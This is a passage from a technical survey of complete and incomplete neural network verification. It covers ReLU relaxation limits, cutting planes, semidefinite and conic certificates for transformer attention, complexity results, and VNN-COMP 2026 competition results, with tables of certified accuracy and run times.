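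*Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) measures the error of a single neuron by the area between the ReLU and the lines that bound it. For the triangle, that area is u|l|/2, so doubling both u and l quadruples it.

### The limit on relaxing one neuron at a time

By 2019 there were many ways to choose the lines and multipliers. Salman and colleagues proved that they share a limit, which is the optimal value of a linear program that relaxes every ReLU to its triangle and uses the tightest ranges the same kind of program can compute. Better solvers, multipliers or slopes can bring a bound closer to this limit but not past it.

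Salman and colleagues then computed the limit itself by solving linear programs for every hidden neuron on a cluster of 1,000 machines. The experiments took more than 22 years of processor time. The table gives results for handwritten-digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. An attack gives a lower bound on the share of test images that the network misclassifies under at least one allowed change, and each proof method gives an upper bound on that share.

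| How the network was trained | Change per pixel | Error under attack | Exact solver, one-hour limit | Tightest triangle relaxation | One backward pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.02 | 10.06% | 13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| Ordinary training | 0.03 | 20.37% | 48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| Ordinary training | 0.05 | 53.37% | 94.04% | 97.95% | 99.39% |
| On attacked images | 0.1 | 15.86% | 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
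| With Wong and Kolter's bound | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

For the network trained on attacked images, the extra computation lowered the bound from 71% to 62%, but the exact solver still did far better. Salman and colleagues also searched for the largest change per pixel that leaves an image's label intact. On digit networks not trained with the bound, the largest change they could prove harmless was 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the smallest change that let an attack succeed.

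In 2019 this looked like a limit on fast verification. It still applies to CROWN and α-CROWN without branching, but branch and bound overcomes it by splitting neurons, and several newer relaxations do so without splitting.

### Tying a neuron to its inputs

One remedy for the impossible averages in the example is to relate each ReLU's output to x and not just to y. The inequality h₁ ≤ x₂ + 1 holds on the whole box because neither 0 nor x₁ + x₂ can exceed x₂ + 1. For the same reason, h₂ ≤ 1 − x₂. Adding the two gives f ≤ 2, which is exact and needs no branching. The triangle's line for h₁, y₁/2 + 1, is the average of h₁ ≤ x₂ + 1 and its counterpart h₁ ≤ x₁ + 1, so it is weaker than the pair.

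*Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (Anderson, Huchette and colleagues, 2018) derives the tightest relaxation of this kind and shows that the triangle relaxation can be looser by any amount. For example, suppose a ReLU sums n inputs, each between −γ and γ. When half the inputs are at γ and half at −γ, the real output and the tightest relaxed output are both 0, but the triangle allows outputs up to γn/2.

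The complete set of inequalities for a neuron with 100 inputs could contain about 5 × 10³⁰ of them, according to the formula for the maximum in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020). A program doesn't have to list them all. It can solve the relaxed problem, find the inequality that the solution violates most, add that inequality and solve again. Finding it takes time proportional to the number of inputs. An inequality added this way is called a cutting plane, or cut, and it excludes the relaxed solution without excluding anything the real network can do.

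Tjandraatmadja and colleagues built a slow and a fast version. The slow one adds cuts to the linear program. The fast one runs an ordinary backward pass, reconstructs the relaxed solution with a forward pass, replaces upper lines that the solution shows to be loose, and computes the bounds again. They tested both on the correctly classified images among the first 1,000 digits of a test set.

| Method | Six layers of 100 neurons | Nine layers of 200 neurons |
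|---|---|---|
| Bound propagation | 160 images, 0.7 s each | 259 images, 5.6 s each |
| Fast version with new lines | 279 images, 8.7 s | 392 images, 57 s |
| Linear program with triangles | 201 images, 51 s | 307 images, 2,825 s |
| Linear program with cuts | 429 images, 137 s | 528 images, 3,451 s |
| Most that any method could prove | 842 images | 911 images |

The fast version verified more images than the triangle linear program in a fraction of the time, so one well-chosen line per neuron can verify more than an exact solution of the older relaxation. But the fast version took about ten times as long as plain bound propagation, and even the slow version left about 400 images undecided on each network.

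### Joining several neurons

These inequalities still treat each ReLU in a layer separately. A joint constraint can cover several at once, such as h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2 in the example. A program could find the 2 by bounding the sum for each of the four combinations of signs and keeping the largest result. The constraint then stays in the relaxation and tightens the bounds on every later layer.

The number of possible constraints grows quickly with the number of neurons in a group. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, use sums in which each neuron has a coefficient of −1, 0 or 1, which gives 4 constraints for a group of two neurons, 20 for three and 72 for four. They therefore build constraints for only two or three neurons at a time, and choose those neurons with a score like the ones used to decide where to branch. Within a limit of nearly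 four hours per query, a verifier with these constraints solved 301 of 344 queries on small digit-recognition networks. It solved 202 without them, and only 94 with joint constraints on nearly all neurons, because those took so long to build. On one of the networks, however, the larger set solved all 36 queries while the selected constraints solved 29, so the extra constraints help when there is time to compute them.

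Cuts can also involve the yes-or-no variables of the exact encoding. In the earlier example with a third ReLU whose input is x₁ − ½, that neuron cannot be on while the other two are off. The inequality a₃ ≤ a₁ + a₂ expresses this constraint, and a relaxed solution with a₃ = 1 and a₁ = a₂ = 0.2 violates it. GCP-CROWN and BICCOS, two extensions of β-CROWN, accept general cuts and find them using a mixed-integer solver. Each cut adds its own non-negative multiplier to the dual.

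*SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared BICCOS and GCP-CROWN with β-CROWN on a small digit network. β-CROWN proved 36% of the images robust in 302 seconds each, BICCOS 38% in 198 seconds and GCP-CROWN 41% in 173 seconds, so the cuts saved time as well as tightening the bound. On a larger convolutional network for digits, none of the three proved any image robust. The test was hard for them because the admissible sets were balls (all images within a given straight-line distance), and bound propagation works best on boxes. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well cuts work on boxes.

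### Semidefinite relaxations

Semidefinite relaxations can capture the dependence between every pair of neurons in a layer. A ReLU satisfies h ≥ 0, h ≥ y and h(h − y) = 0, since either h = 0 or h = y. The last condition contains products of variables, so the relaxation replaces each product with a new variable, arranges these in a matrix M, and requires vᵀMv ≥ 0 for every vector v, which is true of any matrix of actual products. The matrix has about n² entries for n neurons, and the solving time grows roughly as n³. In tests by Chiu, Chen and colleagues, a full semidefinite method proved 53% of images robust on the small digit network, where an attack showed that at most 54% could be. The method took 0.3 hours per image and was too slow for the other eight networks.

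SDP-CROWN keeps part of this advantage with much less computation. It reduces the error from enclosing a ball in a box. In n dimensions, the box's corners are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. Consider max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂) on the disc of radius 1. Bound propagation uses the range [−1, 1] for each input and gets the upper bound (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1, which reaches 1.71 on the disc. The constant 1 is needed only at the corners of the square, which lie outside the disc. Chiu, Chen and colleagues use the semidefinite relaxation to derive a formula that lowers the constant to 0.71, so the bound becomes 1.41, the exact maximum. The formula adds one multiplier per layer instead of a matrix.

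The method works less well on networks whose layers stretch some directions much more than others. A layer's weights turn a ball into a tilted ellipsoid, and SDP-CROWN encloses that in an ellipsoid aligned with the axes, which may be far too wide where the tilted one is narrow. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues keep the tilted shape as a constraint and replace the expensive matrix condition with a simpler one that implies it. They also let the slopes of the lines adapt to the smaller region. Their results on balls, with a limit of 150 seconds per image for the methods that branch, include these three networks:

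| Method | Small digit network | Large colour-image network, trained to limit stretching | Colour-image network, trained on attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| α-CROWN | 1.5%, 1.4 s | 2.5%, 11 s | 0.5%, 2.5 s |
| β-CROWN | 39%, 49 s | 6%, 139 s | 12.5%, 122 s |
| BICCOS | 40.5%, 58 s | 6%, 140 s | 13.5%, 123 s |
| SDP-CROWN | 32.5%, 1.9 s | 63.5%, 39 s | 9%, 8 s |
| New method | 44%, 2.1 s | 66.5%, 7.7 s | 39.5%, 25 s |
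| New method with branching | 49.5%, 8.4 s | 70.5%, 14 s | 49%, 49 s |
| Most that any method could prove | 50.5% | 72.5% | 63.5% |

On the large network, which has about 65,000 neurons, a better description of the region helped far more than two minutes of branching did. The gains depend on the admissible set being a ball. For a box, the separate input ranges already describe the set exactly, so the comparison is little guide to how much the new method would add.

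Even full semidefinite relaxations can leave a gap, because they omit some of the constraints that define the network. *(DNN)^2* (2026) describes a convex formulation with no gap, called a completely positive program. Because it is exact, solving it must be as hard in general as verification itself.

### What NP-completeness rules out

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that exact verification is NP-complete for networks with piecewise-linear activations such as the ReLU (cited in Shmuel and Katz). The problem is to decide whether any input in an admissible set violates the specification, where linear inequalities describe both the set and the specification. It is in NP because anyone can quickly check a proposed violation by running the network. It is NP-complete because every other problem in NP can be translated into it. Unless P = NP, no method can answer correctly for every ReLU network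 in time that grows only polynomially with the network's size. Jordan and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with two layers.

Approximating the maximum is also NP-hard. Adding one more ReLU to the network makes its output g(x) = max(0, f(x) − τ), whose maximum is 0 if the specification holds and positive if it does not. A fast method whose upper bound was always at most 100 times the true maximum would return 0 exactly when the specification holds, and would therefore solve the NP-complete problem. The same argument works for any factor. Guaranteeing a fixed absolute error is no easier, because multiplying the last layer's weights by a large enough number makes any fixed error negligible.

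These results apply to the hardest networks and specifications, and many real cases are much easier. A million-neuron network with only ten unstable neurons needs at most 1,024 linear programs, one for each combination of signs. A network with no unstable neurons is linear on the admissible set, so one backward pass gives the exact answer. Some structures also make the problem easy. *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification* (2026) gives conditions under which a polynomial relaxation is exact for one-layer networks in which each neuron shares inputs with at most one other.

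Even small networks can be slow to verify exactly. Salman and colleagues' exact solver finished within its one-hour limit on the networks trained with Wong and Kolter's bound, but ran out of time on others that also had 200 hidden neurons. They also report that Reluplex, an early exact verifier, could take several hours on a network with 300 neurons and only five inputs. A network's size is therefore not enough to predict how long an exact answer will take, and a monitor needs a rule for cases that run out of time.

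### How much normal traffic a cheap bound can clear

If a monitor can run only one backward pass, the share of inputs it can prove safe depends heavily on the width of the admissible set. On Salman and colleagues' ordinary digit network, one pass proved that about 65% of the images were classified correctly and robust to changes of up to 0.02 per pixel. The share fell to 24% at 0.03 and to less than 1% at 0.05. The network also became more vulnerable over this range, but much more slowly. At 0.03, the exact solver proved 51% of the images robust, so a one-pass monitor would have left at least 27% of all images undecided even though they were safe.

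The fall is steep because a layer's total error grows faster than the ranges of its neurons. A neuron with the range m ± r is unstable only if |m| < r, and its upper line then lies at most (r² − m²)/(2r) above the ReLU. If the centres m are spread evenly around zero, doubling r doubles both the number of unstable neurons and their average error, so the layer's total error quadruples. In deeper layers it can grow faster still, because r already includes the errors of earlier layers.

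Training can limit the number of unstable neurons. On the network trained with Wong and Kolter's bound, one pass proved 82% of the images robust to changes of 0.1 per pixel, and the exact solver proved 86%. The single pass therefore left only about 4% of the images safe but unproven, few enough to send to a slower check. But such training lowers accuracy when the input sets are wide. When Salman and colleagues trained the same kind of network for changes of 0.3, it misclassified 39% of the unchanged digits.

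An operator who cannot retrain the model can still choose narrower admissible sets, or stop calculations early when they are unlikely to succeed. Bound propagation computes the ranges layer by layer, so the monitor can count unstable neurons as it goes. If past cases with that many unstable neurons almost never cleared, the monitor can skip the rest of the computation and send the request to another check.

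## Bounds for attention and transformer blocks

A ReLU has a single input, so the error of its relaxation depends on one range. Several steps of a transformer combine two or more uncertain quantities. At each position, an attention head multiplies the token's activations by a weight matrix to get a list of numbers called the query, q. From every token j so far it computes a key, k_j, and a value, v_j, in the same way. The head then computes

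s_j = q·k_j / √d_k,  a_j = exp(s_j) / Σ exp(s_l),  output = Σ a_j v_j,

where d_k is the length of the query and the sums run over all tokens so far. The middle step, softmax, turns the scores s_j into positive weights a_j that add up to 1, so the output is a weighted average of the values.

If the tokens can vary within an admissible set, q and k_j both vary, so every score contains products of uncertain numbers. The output does too, because a_j and v_j both vary. Layer normalization, which GPT-2 applies before each attention step and each feed-forward step, adds a division by an uncertain standard deviation.

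*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first verifier for transformers, which extends CROWN to these steps. The verifier treats division as multiplication by a reciprocal, so it needs bounds only for products and for functions of one variable. Attention links every position in the text to every other, which makes CROWN's backward pass slow. The verifier therefore carries bounds forward through the attention layers and runs the backward pass elsewhere, which shortens that pass by a factor proportional to the length of the text.

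Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021), in *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers*, used zonotopes instead of linear bounds. The changes they could prove harmless were on average 28 times as large as with the earlier method they compared against. For a high share of the long sentences they tested, they also proved that a classifier's answer stays the same whichever words are replaced by any of their synonyms. Checking every combination would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, credit the zonotope method mainly with speed, since its results do not surpass those of Shi and colleagues' backward method.

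### Products of queries and keys

Let x and y each lie between −1 and 1. The graph of xy is a saddle, and two planes touch it from above:

xy ≤ 1 + x − y  and  xy ≤ 1 − x + y.

Shi and colleagues always use the first plane. They prove that no plane above the saddle has a smaller average error over the box, though the second plane has the same average error.

A small average error does not guarantee a good bound for the whole network, because x and y may depend on the same input. Suppose x = t and y = −t. The product is −t², which is never above 0. The first plane becomes 1 + 2t and gives a bound of 3, which is worse than the 1 from interval arithmetic. The second plane also gives 3. The average of the two planes is the constant 1, so it gives a bound of 1.

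Any mix of the two planes is valid. Huang and colleagues choose the proportions by gradient steps, much as α-CROWN chooses its slopes. They tested small text classifiers with up to three layers, moving the vector for one word within a given distance. Choosing the proportions this way raised the average distance they could prove harmless from 0.130 to 0.142 on three-layer classifiers of Yelp reviews, and from 0.271 to 0.279 on a second set of sentences. A single check took up to 100 seconds, compared with at most 21 seconds with the fixed plane.

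Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, arrive at the same mixes by another route. If U₁ and U₂ are the two planes, the lower of them at any point is

U₁ − max(0, U₁ − U₂).

Replacing this ReLU by its lower line, with slope α, gives (1 − α)U₁ + αU₂, so methods for choosing ReLU slopes can also choose the mix of U₁ and U₂. In the best case on six-layer text classifiers, Liu and colleagues proved robustness to changes 3.6 times as large as Shi and colleagues' method could. On one of the two datasets, the search for the largest provable change averaged 974 seconds per case, compared with 11 for Shi and colleagues' method. A version that picks one plane by a quick rule took 13 seconds and proved robustness to changes up to 1.8 times as large as Shi and colleagues' method could.

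### Softmax

*Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) bounds the whole softmax from below by convex functions and from above by concave ones. A verifier using planes tangent to these functions proved more digit images robust than it did with earlier linear bounds. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) shows how to solve the softmax step exactly when only each score's range is known.

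Suppose three tokens have values 3, 1 and 0, and each score can be anywhere from −1 to 1. Any one attention weight can then be as large as 0.787. Bounding the weights separately gives an upper bound on the output of 3 × 0.787 + 1 × 0.787 = 3.15, even though a weighted average of 3, 1 and 0 cannot exceed 3.

At the true maximum, each score is at one end of its range, because raising one score while the others stay fixed always moves the average toward that token's value. The tokens with the largest values have scores at the upper end, and the rest have scores at the lower end. A program can therefore sort the K tokens by value and check the K + 1 ways to divide the list. Here, raising the scores of the top zero, one, two or three tokens gives 1.33, 2.47, 1.87 and 1.33, so the maximum is 2.47.

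Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi prove that no valid bound that uses only the score ranges and fixed values can be lower. On small attention models that tell the digit 0 from the digit 1, with each image cut into 16 patches, CROWN certified 20.3% of the correctly classified images as robust to changes of 0.03 per pixel. With the exact softmax step, the share rose to 77.8%. The gain was smaller on models that classify clothing images and also have a feed-forward part, because the softmax was no longer the main source of looseness. The certified rate on those models rose from 5.6% to 14.0% for changes of 0.02 per pixel.

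In a test on digit models with a single complete block and no layer normalization, the sorting took about 0.02% of the 1.13 seconds per image. Nearly all the rest went into computing the ranges and the other bounds. CROWN alone took 0.11 seconds.

### Layer normalization and the cost of separate bounds

Layer normalization subtracts the mean of a token's activations, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves that, for any input, no normalized activation can exceed √(d − 1) in size before the scale and shift, where d is the number of activations. For GPT-2 small, d is 768 and the limit is 27.7. The normalized activations have a mean square of about 1, so most are far below this limit, and it does little to bound the effect of a small change.

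Some verification studies use models without layer normalization's division by the standard deviation. Shi and colleagues removed it to get tighter bounds, and Liu and colleagues' six-layer models also lack it. GPT-2 keeps the division, so their results are weaker evidence about models like it.

*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) explains why bound propagation does so badly here. The method bounds each term with its own line, which must cover that term's maximum even though the terms cannot all reach their maxima together. For example, x₁² + x₂² has a maximum of 1 on a disc of radius 1. Any line that stays above x₁² from −1 to 1 must be at least 1 at both ends, and so at least 1 in the middle. The same is true of x₂², so the two lines add up to at least 2 at the centre, where the function is 0. With d squares on a ball of radius 1, the bound is at least d, while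 the true maximum is still 1.

The variance inside layer normalization is a sum of this kind. Suppose the activations change by a vector of length at most ρ. The squared deviations of the change from its mean add up to at most ρ², so its variance is at most ρ²/d. But a single deviation can reach ρ√((d − 1)/d), so bounding all d of them separately gives a variance bound of (d − 1)ρ²/d, which is too large by a factor of d − 1, or 767 in GPT-2 small. Better slopes do not help, since the argument about the centre applies to any line. The factor depends strongly on the shape of the admissible set. If each activation can instead change by up to ρ independently, the same calculation gives a factor of only about 4.

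Ataei proves a general version for methods that bound one operation at a time, including CROWN and α-CROWN. After removing a function's constant and linear terms, these methods use the sum of the operations' separate maxima as the bound on what remains, whereas the true value is the maximum of the sum.

This matters for bounds that pass through several blocks. One way to get them is to replace each block with its linear approximation at the actual input and bound the remainder. Ataei computed how loose the separate bounds should be on 132 such remainders in GPT-2 small when one token's activations change by at most 0.2% of their length. The predicted overestimate had a median of 140 and ranged from 33 to 722. For changes of up to 0.1%, CROWN's bounds were 1.26 to 2.34 times the predicted sums.

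With softmax counted as one operation, the feed-forward activation function and the products of attention weights and values contributed between 79% and 92% of the sum in these blocks, so layer normalization was not the main cause. The remainder term grows with the square of the change, so overestimating it 140-fold does little harm for tiny changes but a lot for larger ones.

### When the worst case for a head can be computed exactly

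These losses are a reason to bound several operations together, as Ataei does for one attention head. Ataei bounds the head's output along a fixed direction, such as the one a linear probe uses, as the tokens vary within given sets.

Finding the exact maximum is NP-hard when the token that supplies the query and one other token both vary in boxes, even if there are only two tokens and their values are constant. In that case, the output depends only on the score between the two tokens, which contains a term uᵀQu′, where u and u′ are the changes to the tokens and Q comes from the head's weights. This term reaches its maximum with every entry of u and u′ at one end of its range, so maximizing it means searching an exponential number of sign patterns. For suitable weights, the search is equivalent to the NP-hard maximum-cut problem, which asks how to divide the points of a graph into two groups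 so that as many links as possible run between the groups.

Approximating the answer is also hard. If the score can move by an amount between 1.12 and 2, where 1.12 is enough to triple one token's weight relative to another's, then no polynomial-time method can always keep its error within 1/200 of the output's full range unless P = NP. These proofs use boxes; for balls, Ataei solves one simple case and leaves the general problem open.

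If the query is fixed, the problem becomes easy. Each score then depends on only one token. Let h_j be the value of token j along the chosen direction. The output exceeds a number λ exactly when

Σ exp(s_j)(h_j − λ) > 0.

Each term involves a different token, so a program can maximize the terms one by one and add up the results. If the total is negative, λ is a proven upper bound, and if it is positive, some admissible input exceeds λ. Trying different values of λ finds the tightest upper bound to any desired accuracy. On GPT-2 small, this took a median of 0.13 seconds per head.

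Lists of word substitutions are also solvable, even if the query varies, because a program can try each query option in turn. If ten words have five options each, one head needs five fixed-query calculations instead of nearly ten million runs. This works in the first layer, where each token's activations come from a single word. In later layers, the activations also depend on earlier words, so the options for different tokens are no longer independent. For the same reason, a query from an operator's fixed template stays fixed only in the first layer, unless nothing before it can change.

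### The conic certificate

For a varying query, Ataei constructs two upper bounds. The faster one gives each token its highest possible value, then shifts as much attention as the score ranges allow toward the tokens with the highest values. Once the ranges are known, this greedy bound takes 1.4 seconds to compute for a million tokens. It can be loose because it chooses scores and values independently, although a change that raises a token's score may lower its value.

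For changes of size ρ, the greedy bound's error and the output's movement are both proportional to ρ, so the bound can overestimate by the same fraction however small the changes are. Ataei gives an example where no bound that uses only score ranges and value ranges can avoid this. The exact softmax method of Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi has the same limitation because it also uses only these ranges.

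The tighter bound, the conic certificate, accounts for how scores and values vary together. It is a semidefinite relaxation whose matrix contains variables for the products of attention weights and token changes. To include the softmax, write t_j for the logarithm of a_j. The equation a_j = exp(t_j) then splits into two inequalities:

- a_j ≥ exp(t_j) describes a convex set, so the solver can impose it exactly;
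- a_j ≤ exp(t_j) does not, so the relaxation replaces the exponential curve by the straight chord between the ends of t_j's range.

If the range of t_j has width w, the chord lies above the curve by at most w²/8 times the largest possible weight. The width is proportional to ρ, so this error is proportional to ρ². Ataei proves that the errors from the query–key products and from the link between weights and values shrink at least as fast. Halving ρ therefore cuts the gap to about a quarter, and as ρ falls the gap becomes negligible compared with the change in the output. Ataei also gives an example in which the gap is proportional to ρ², so no better rate holds for this relaxation in general.

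The same theorem gives an upper limit on the gap, which a program can compute before it solves the relaxation. A monitor could use this limit to skip heads whose bounds would be too loose to be useful. In the tests on GPT-2, the median ratio of the actual gap to the limit was 21%, so the limit typically overestimated the gap by a factor of about five.

### A safe bound from an inexact solver

Solvers for such problems return approximate answers, and a slightly low answer is not an upper bound. In a preliminary run on small artificial heads, Ataei found that in 230 of 60,154 cases the solver's value was below a value the relaxed problem could reach, by up to 0.00066. A monitor that relied on such a value could miss a violation.

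Weak duality guarantees a valid bound only for feasible multipliers. In a conic program, feasible multipliers must satisfy a set of equations exactly, but a solver satisfies them only approximately. For example, suppose we want to maximize x subject to 3x ≤ 6, with x known to lie between 0 and 10. The correct multiplier is ⅓, which gives a bound of 2. If the solver returns 0.333, its dual value is 0.333 × 6 = 1.998, which is below the true maximum.

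The remedy is to bound the term that the multiplier leaves over. Since x = 0.333 × 3x + 0.001x, and 0.001x is at most 0.01, x cannot exceed 1.998 + 0.01 = 2.008. Ataei applies the same idea to the full relaxation. Every ordinary variable has a known range, which limits its leftover term. The limits on the matrix's diagonal entries, together with the largest eigenvalue of the leftover matrix, limit the matrix's leftover term. A further allowance covers rounding errors in the calculation itself.

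The bound is valid for any multipliers the solver returns, so an operator can stop the solver early. On GPT-2, accepting a less precise solution made solving five times faster, and the safe bound was typically only 0.0000002 above the solver's dual value. The correction is larger when the multipliers are poor, so stopping very early might make the bound too loose to be useful.

### Tests on GPT-2 small

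Ataei tested the certificate on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, using five prompts of 19 to 22 tokens. Each token's normalized activations could move within a ball whose radius was a fixed percentage of their length. The certificate bounded each head's output along the direction of its output on the unchanged prompt. The table shows median relative gaps at the fifth token with a varying query. A relative gap of 1 means the bound overshoots by as much as the output can move.

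| Method | 0.1% change | 0.2% change | 0.5% change | 1% change | Time per head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN | 0.083 | 0.186 | 0.636 | 2.17 | 0.01–0.02 s |
| α-CROWN | 0.072 | 0.159 | 0.527 | 1.72 | 0.2–0.7 s |
| Greedy bound | 0.205 | 0.213 | 0.233 | 0.269 | milliseconds to seconds |
| Conic certificate | 0.0093 | 0.019 | 0.048 | 0.098 | 22 s (median) |

Interval arithmetic gave bounds too loose to be useful, with median gaps from 7.2 to 19.2. The true worst case is unknown when the query varies, so Ataei measured each gap from the highest output a search found, and the true gaps are no larger than these.

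The conic certificate was tighter than CROWN and α-CROWN in every case, but it took over a thousand times as long as CROWN. The greedy bound may be more interesting for a monitor. CROWN is tighter for the smallest changes, but the greedy bound is tighter from 0.5% upward, and at 1% its gap is an eighth of CROWN's. Running α-CROWN for 500 steps instead of 20 changed its typical gap relative to the certificate's by less than 0.1%.

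GPT-2's attention is sensitive to even a 1% change. At that size, the computed ranges typically allow some token's attention weight to vary by a factor of about 14. Averaged over more positions in the text, the certificate was within 10% of the output's range in only 37% of cases at 1%, compared with all cases at 0.2% or less. Branching on the scores, with 24 solves per head on one prompt, reduced the median relative gap at 1% from 0.087 to 0.020, but at 22 seconds per solve this takes about nine minutes for one head.

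With the query fixed, Ataei could compare every method with the exact worst case. For a 1% change, CROWN's median gap was 0.113 and the certificate's was 0.022. CROWN is thus much more usable when the query is fixed, and its gap also shrinks roughly with the square of the change. In all 2,880 cases at the fifth token, an ordinary search found the exact worst case to within a billionth of the spread of the values. Searching for violations therefore works very well on a single head, and nearly all of the extra computation goes into proving that nothing worse exists.

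Solving time grows quickly with the length of the text. The median rises from 22 seconds at the fifth token to 115 at the ninth and 382 at the thirteenth, as the matrix in the relaxation grows from 966 rows to 1,738 and then 2,510. Ataei did not run the certificate with a varying query past the thirteenth token. Even at the fifth, covering all 144 heads for one prompt, one after another, would take about 53 minutes on the same workstation, which had no GPU. Ataei also describes a sparser relaxation that keeps the guarantee and grows only in proportion to the number of tokens, but did not measure how tight it is.

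The certificate covers continuous changes to the activations entering one head, after layer normalization, with each token's activations changing independently. A word substitution early in the prompt changes the activations of many later tokens together, and in deeper layers it may change them by far more than 1%. A bound on one head is also not enough to bound a probe's score. GPT-2 adds the outputs of the twelve heads in a block, so an operator could add their twelve bounds to bound the attention step. But the heads may reach their maxima on different inputs, so this sum of separate maxima may again be looser than necessary. The feed-forward step and all later blocks would also need their own bounds.

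## How cost and certified coverage change with model size

Ataei's tests covered one head at a time in GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters and twelve blocks. Deployed models are far bigger, and each measure of size affects a bound differently. The number of parameters largely determines how much arithmetic and memory one pass needs. Depth, the number of layers in sequence, determines how many times errors in the ranges pass from one layer to the next. The number of perturbed dimensions is how many of the input's numbers can vary within the admissible set. Context length is how many tokens the model reads together.

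A billion-parameter network can be easy to bound if only one input number varies. A program can cut that number's range into 1,000 pieces and run interval arithmetic on each, which takes about as much computation as 2,000 forward passes. Interval arithmetic is crude, but each piece is so narrow that it may still give a useful bound. If ten input numbers vary, cutting each range as finely gives 10³⁰ pieces.

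### Parameter counts in the verification competition

Developers of verifiers have compared their tools every year since 2020 in the VNN-COMP competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the results of thirteen tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Each task consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. A correct proof or a valid violation earns 10 points, an unanswered task earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150 points. The organizers ran the tools on rented servers of equal price. Most teams, including the top four, chose a machine with one A10G GPU and 24 GB of GPU memory.

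The largest network in the competition, the image classifier VGG16, has 138 million parameters, slightly more than GPT-2 small. Its input has 150,528 numbers, but in some of its tasks only one pixel can change, so at most three of those numbers vary. The time limits for its 18 tasks average 20 minutes.

The networks in the competition's transformer benchmark have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters each. They are vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process the patches like tokens. Because transformers are hard to verify, the designers limited them to two or three layers with three attention heads each. They also replaced layer normalization with batch normalization, which is a fixed linear step once training ends. Each of the image's 3,072 numbers can change by up to 1/255, and the time limit is 100 seconds. The inclusion of VGG16 in the competition therefore doesn't show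 that verifiers can handle a transformer of the same size.

The results for other networks show how little the parameter count predicts. The winning tool settled these shares of the tasks, either with a proof or with a violation:

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Average time limit | Settled by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
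| Image generators | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 17 min | 20 of 21 |
| Fully connected image classifiers | 0.6–1.1 million | 784–3,072 | 30 s | 152 of 180 |
| Residual image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 160 of 200 |

The image generators include the largest networks in the table, yet the winner settled nearly all their tasks, probably because only five inputs vary. The comparison is not controlled, because the time limits differ and the residual benchmark excludes images that plain CROWN could already verify.

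Verifiers have improved greatly on small networks. When researchers first verified the collision-avoidance networks, the tasks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 tasks, taking no more than two minutes on each task.

### Winners and wrong answers

α,β-CROWN, which combines the bounds and branching described earlier, won. It scored 2,344 points in the main track and settled 3,164 of 3,373 tasks. It had also won every year from 2021 to 2024, according to Vorobyov and Ilyushin, and again in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). Teams in 2025 could choose from the same three types of server.

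Vibecheck, a newcomer, came second with 2,279 points and 3,108 settled tasks. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, wrote it in two months under the direction of developers at Stony Brook University. Vibecheck combines known techniques with a fast branch-and-bound solver that its developers think may be new. A small team with an AI system can now produce a verifier that nearly matches one developed over many years, which should make it easier to adapt verifiers to new kinds of models.

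SuperSimple's results give a rough idea of how much branching contributes. The tool searches for violations by gradient steps, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, without branching. It found 1,007 violations, against 1,182 for the winner, but proved only 544 properties, against 1,982. Part of the gap in proofs is because SuperSimple's results cover fewer benchmarks and several benchmarks exclude the easiest proofs. Even so, on the collision-avoidance networks it proved 54 properties and the winner proved 139. As with single attention heads, most of the work goes into proving the safe cases.

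The organizers recorded 1 incorrect result for α,β-CROWN, 94 for the fourth-placed NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum and 955 for Agate, a new tool with a bug that made its reported violations invalid. Vibecheck and the third-placed PyRAT had none. These counts include violations reported without a valid example, so they are not all false proofs. For most tasks, nobody knows the right answer in advance, so the organizers detect a false proof only if another tool finds a violation. A false proof can therefore go unnoticed when the violation is hard to find. To address this, one benchmark encodes logic puzzles with known answers, and another contains networks with deliberately hidden violations. In the longer term, the organizers want tools to supply certificates that others can check.

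### The price of training for verification

Training a network to be easier to verify can lower its accuracy, as it did for the digit classifiers. Ladner and colleagues report results for six image classifiers trained by adding interval bounds to the training objective. Standard accuracy is the share of unchanged test images that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share for which α,β-CROWN also proved, within 1,000 seconds, that no allowed change alters the answer.

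| Images and allowed change | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unsolved after 1,000 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Normal width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Normal width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Normal width | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
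| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

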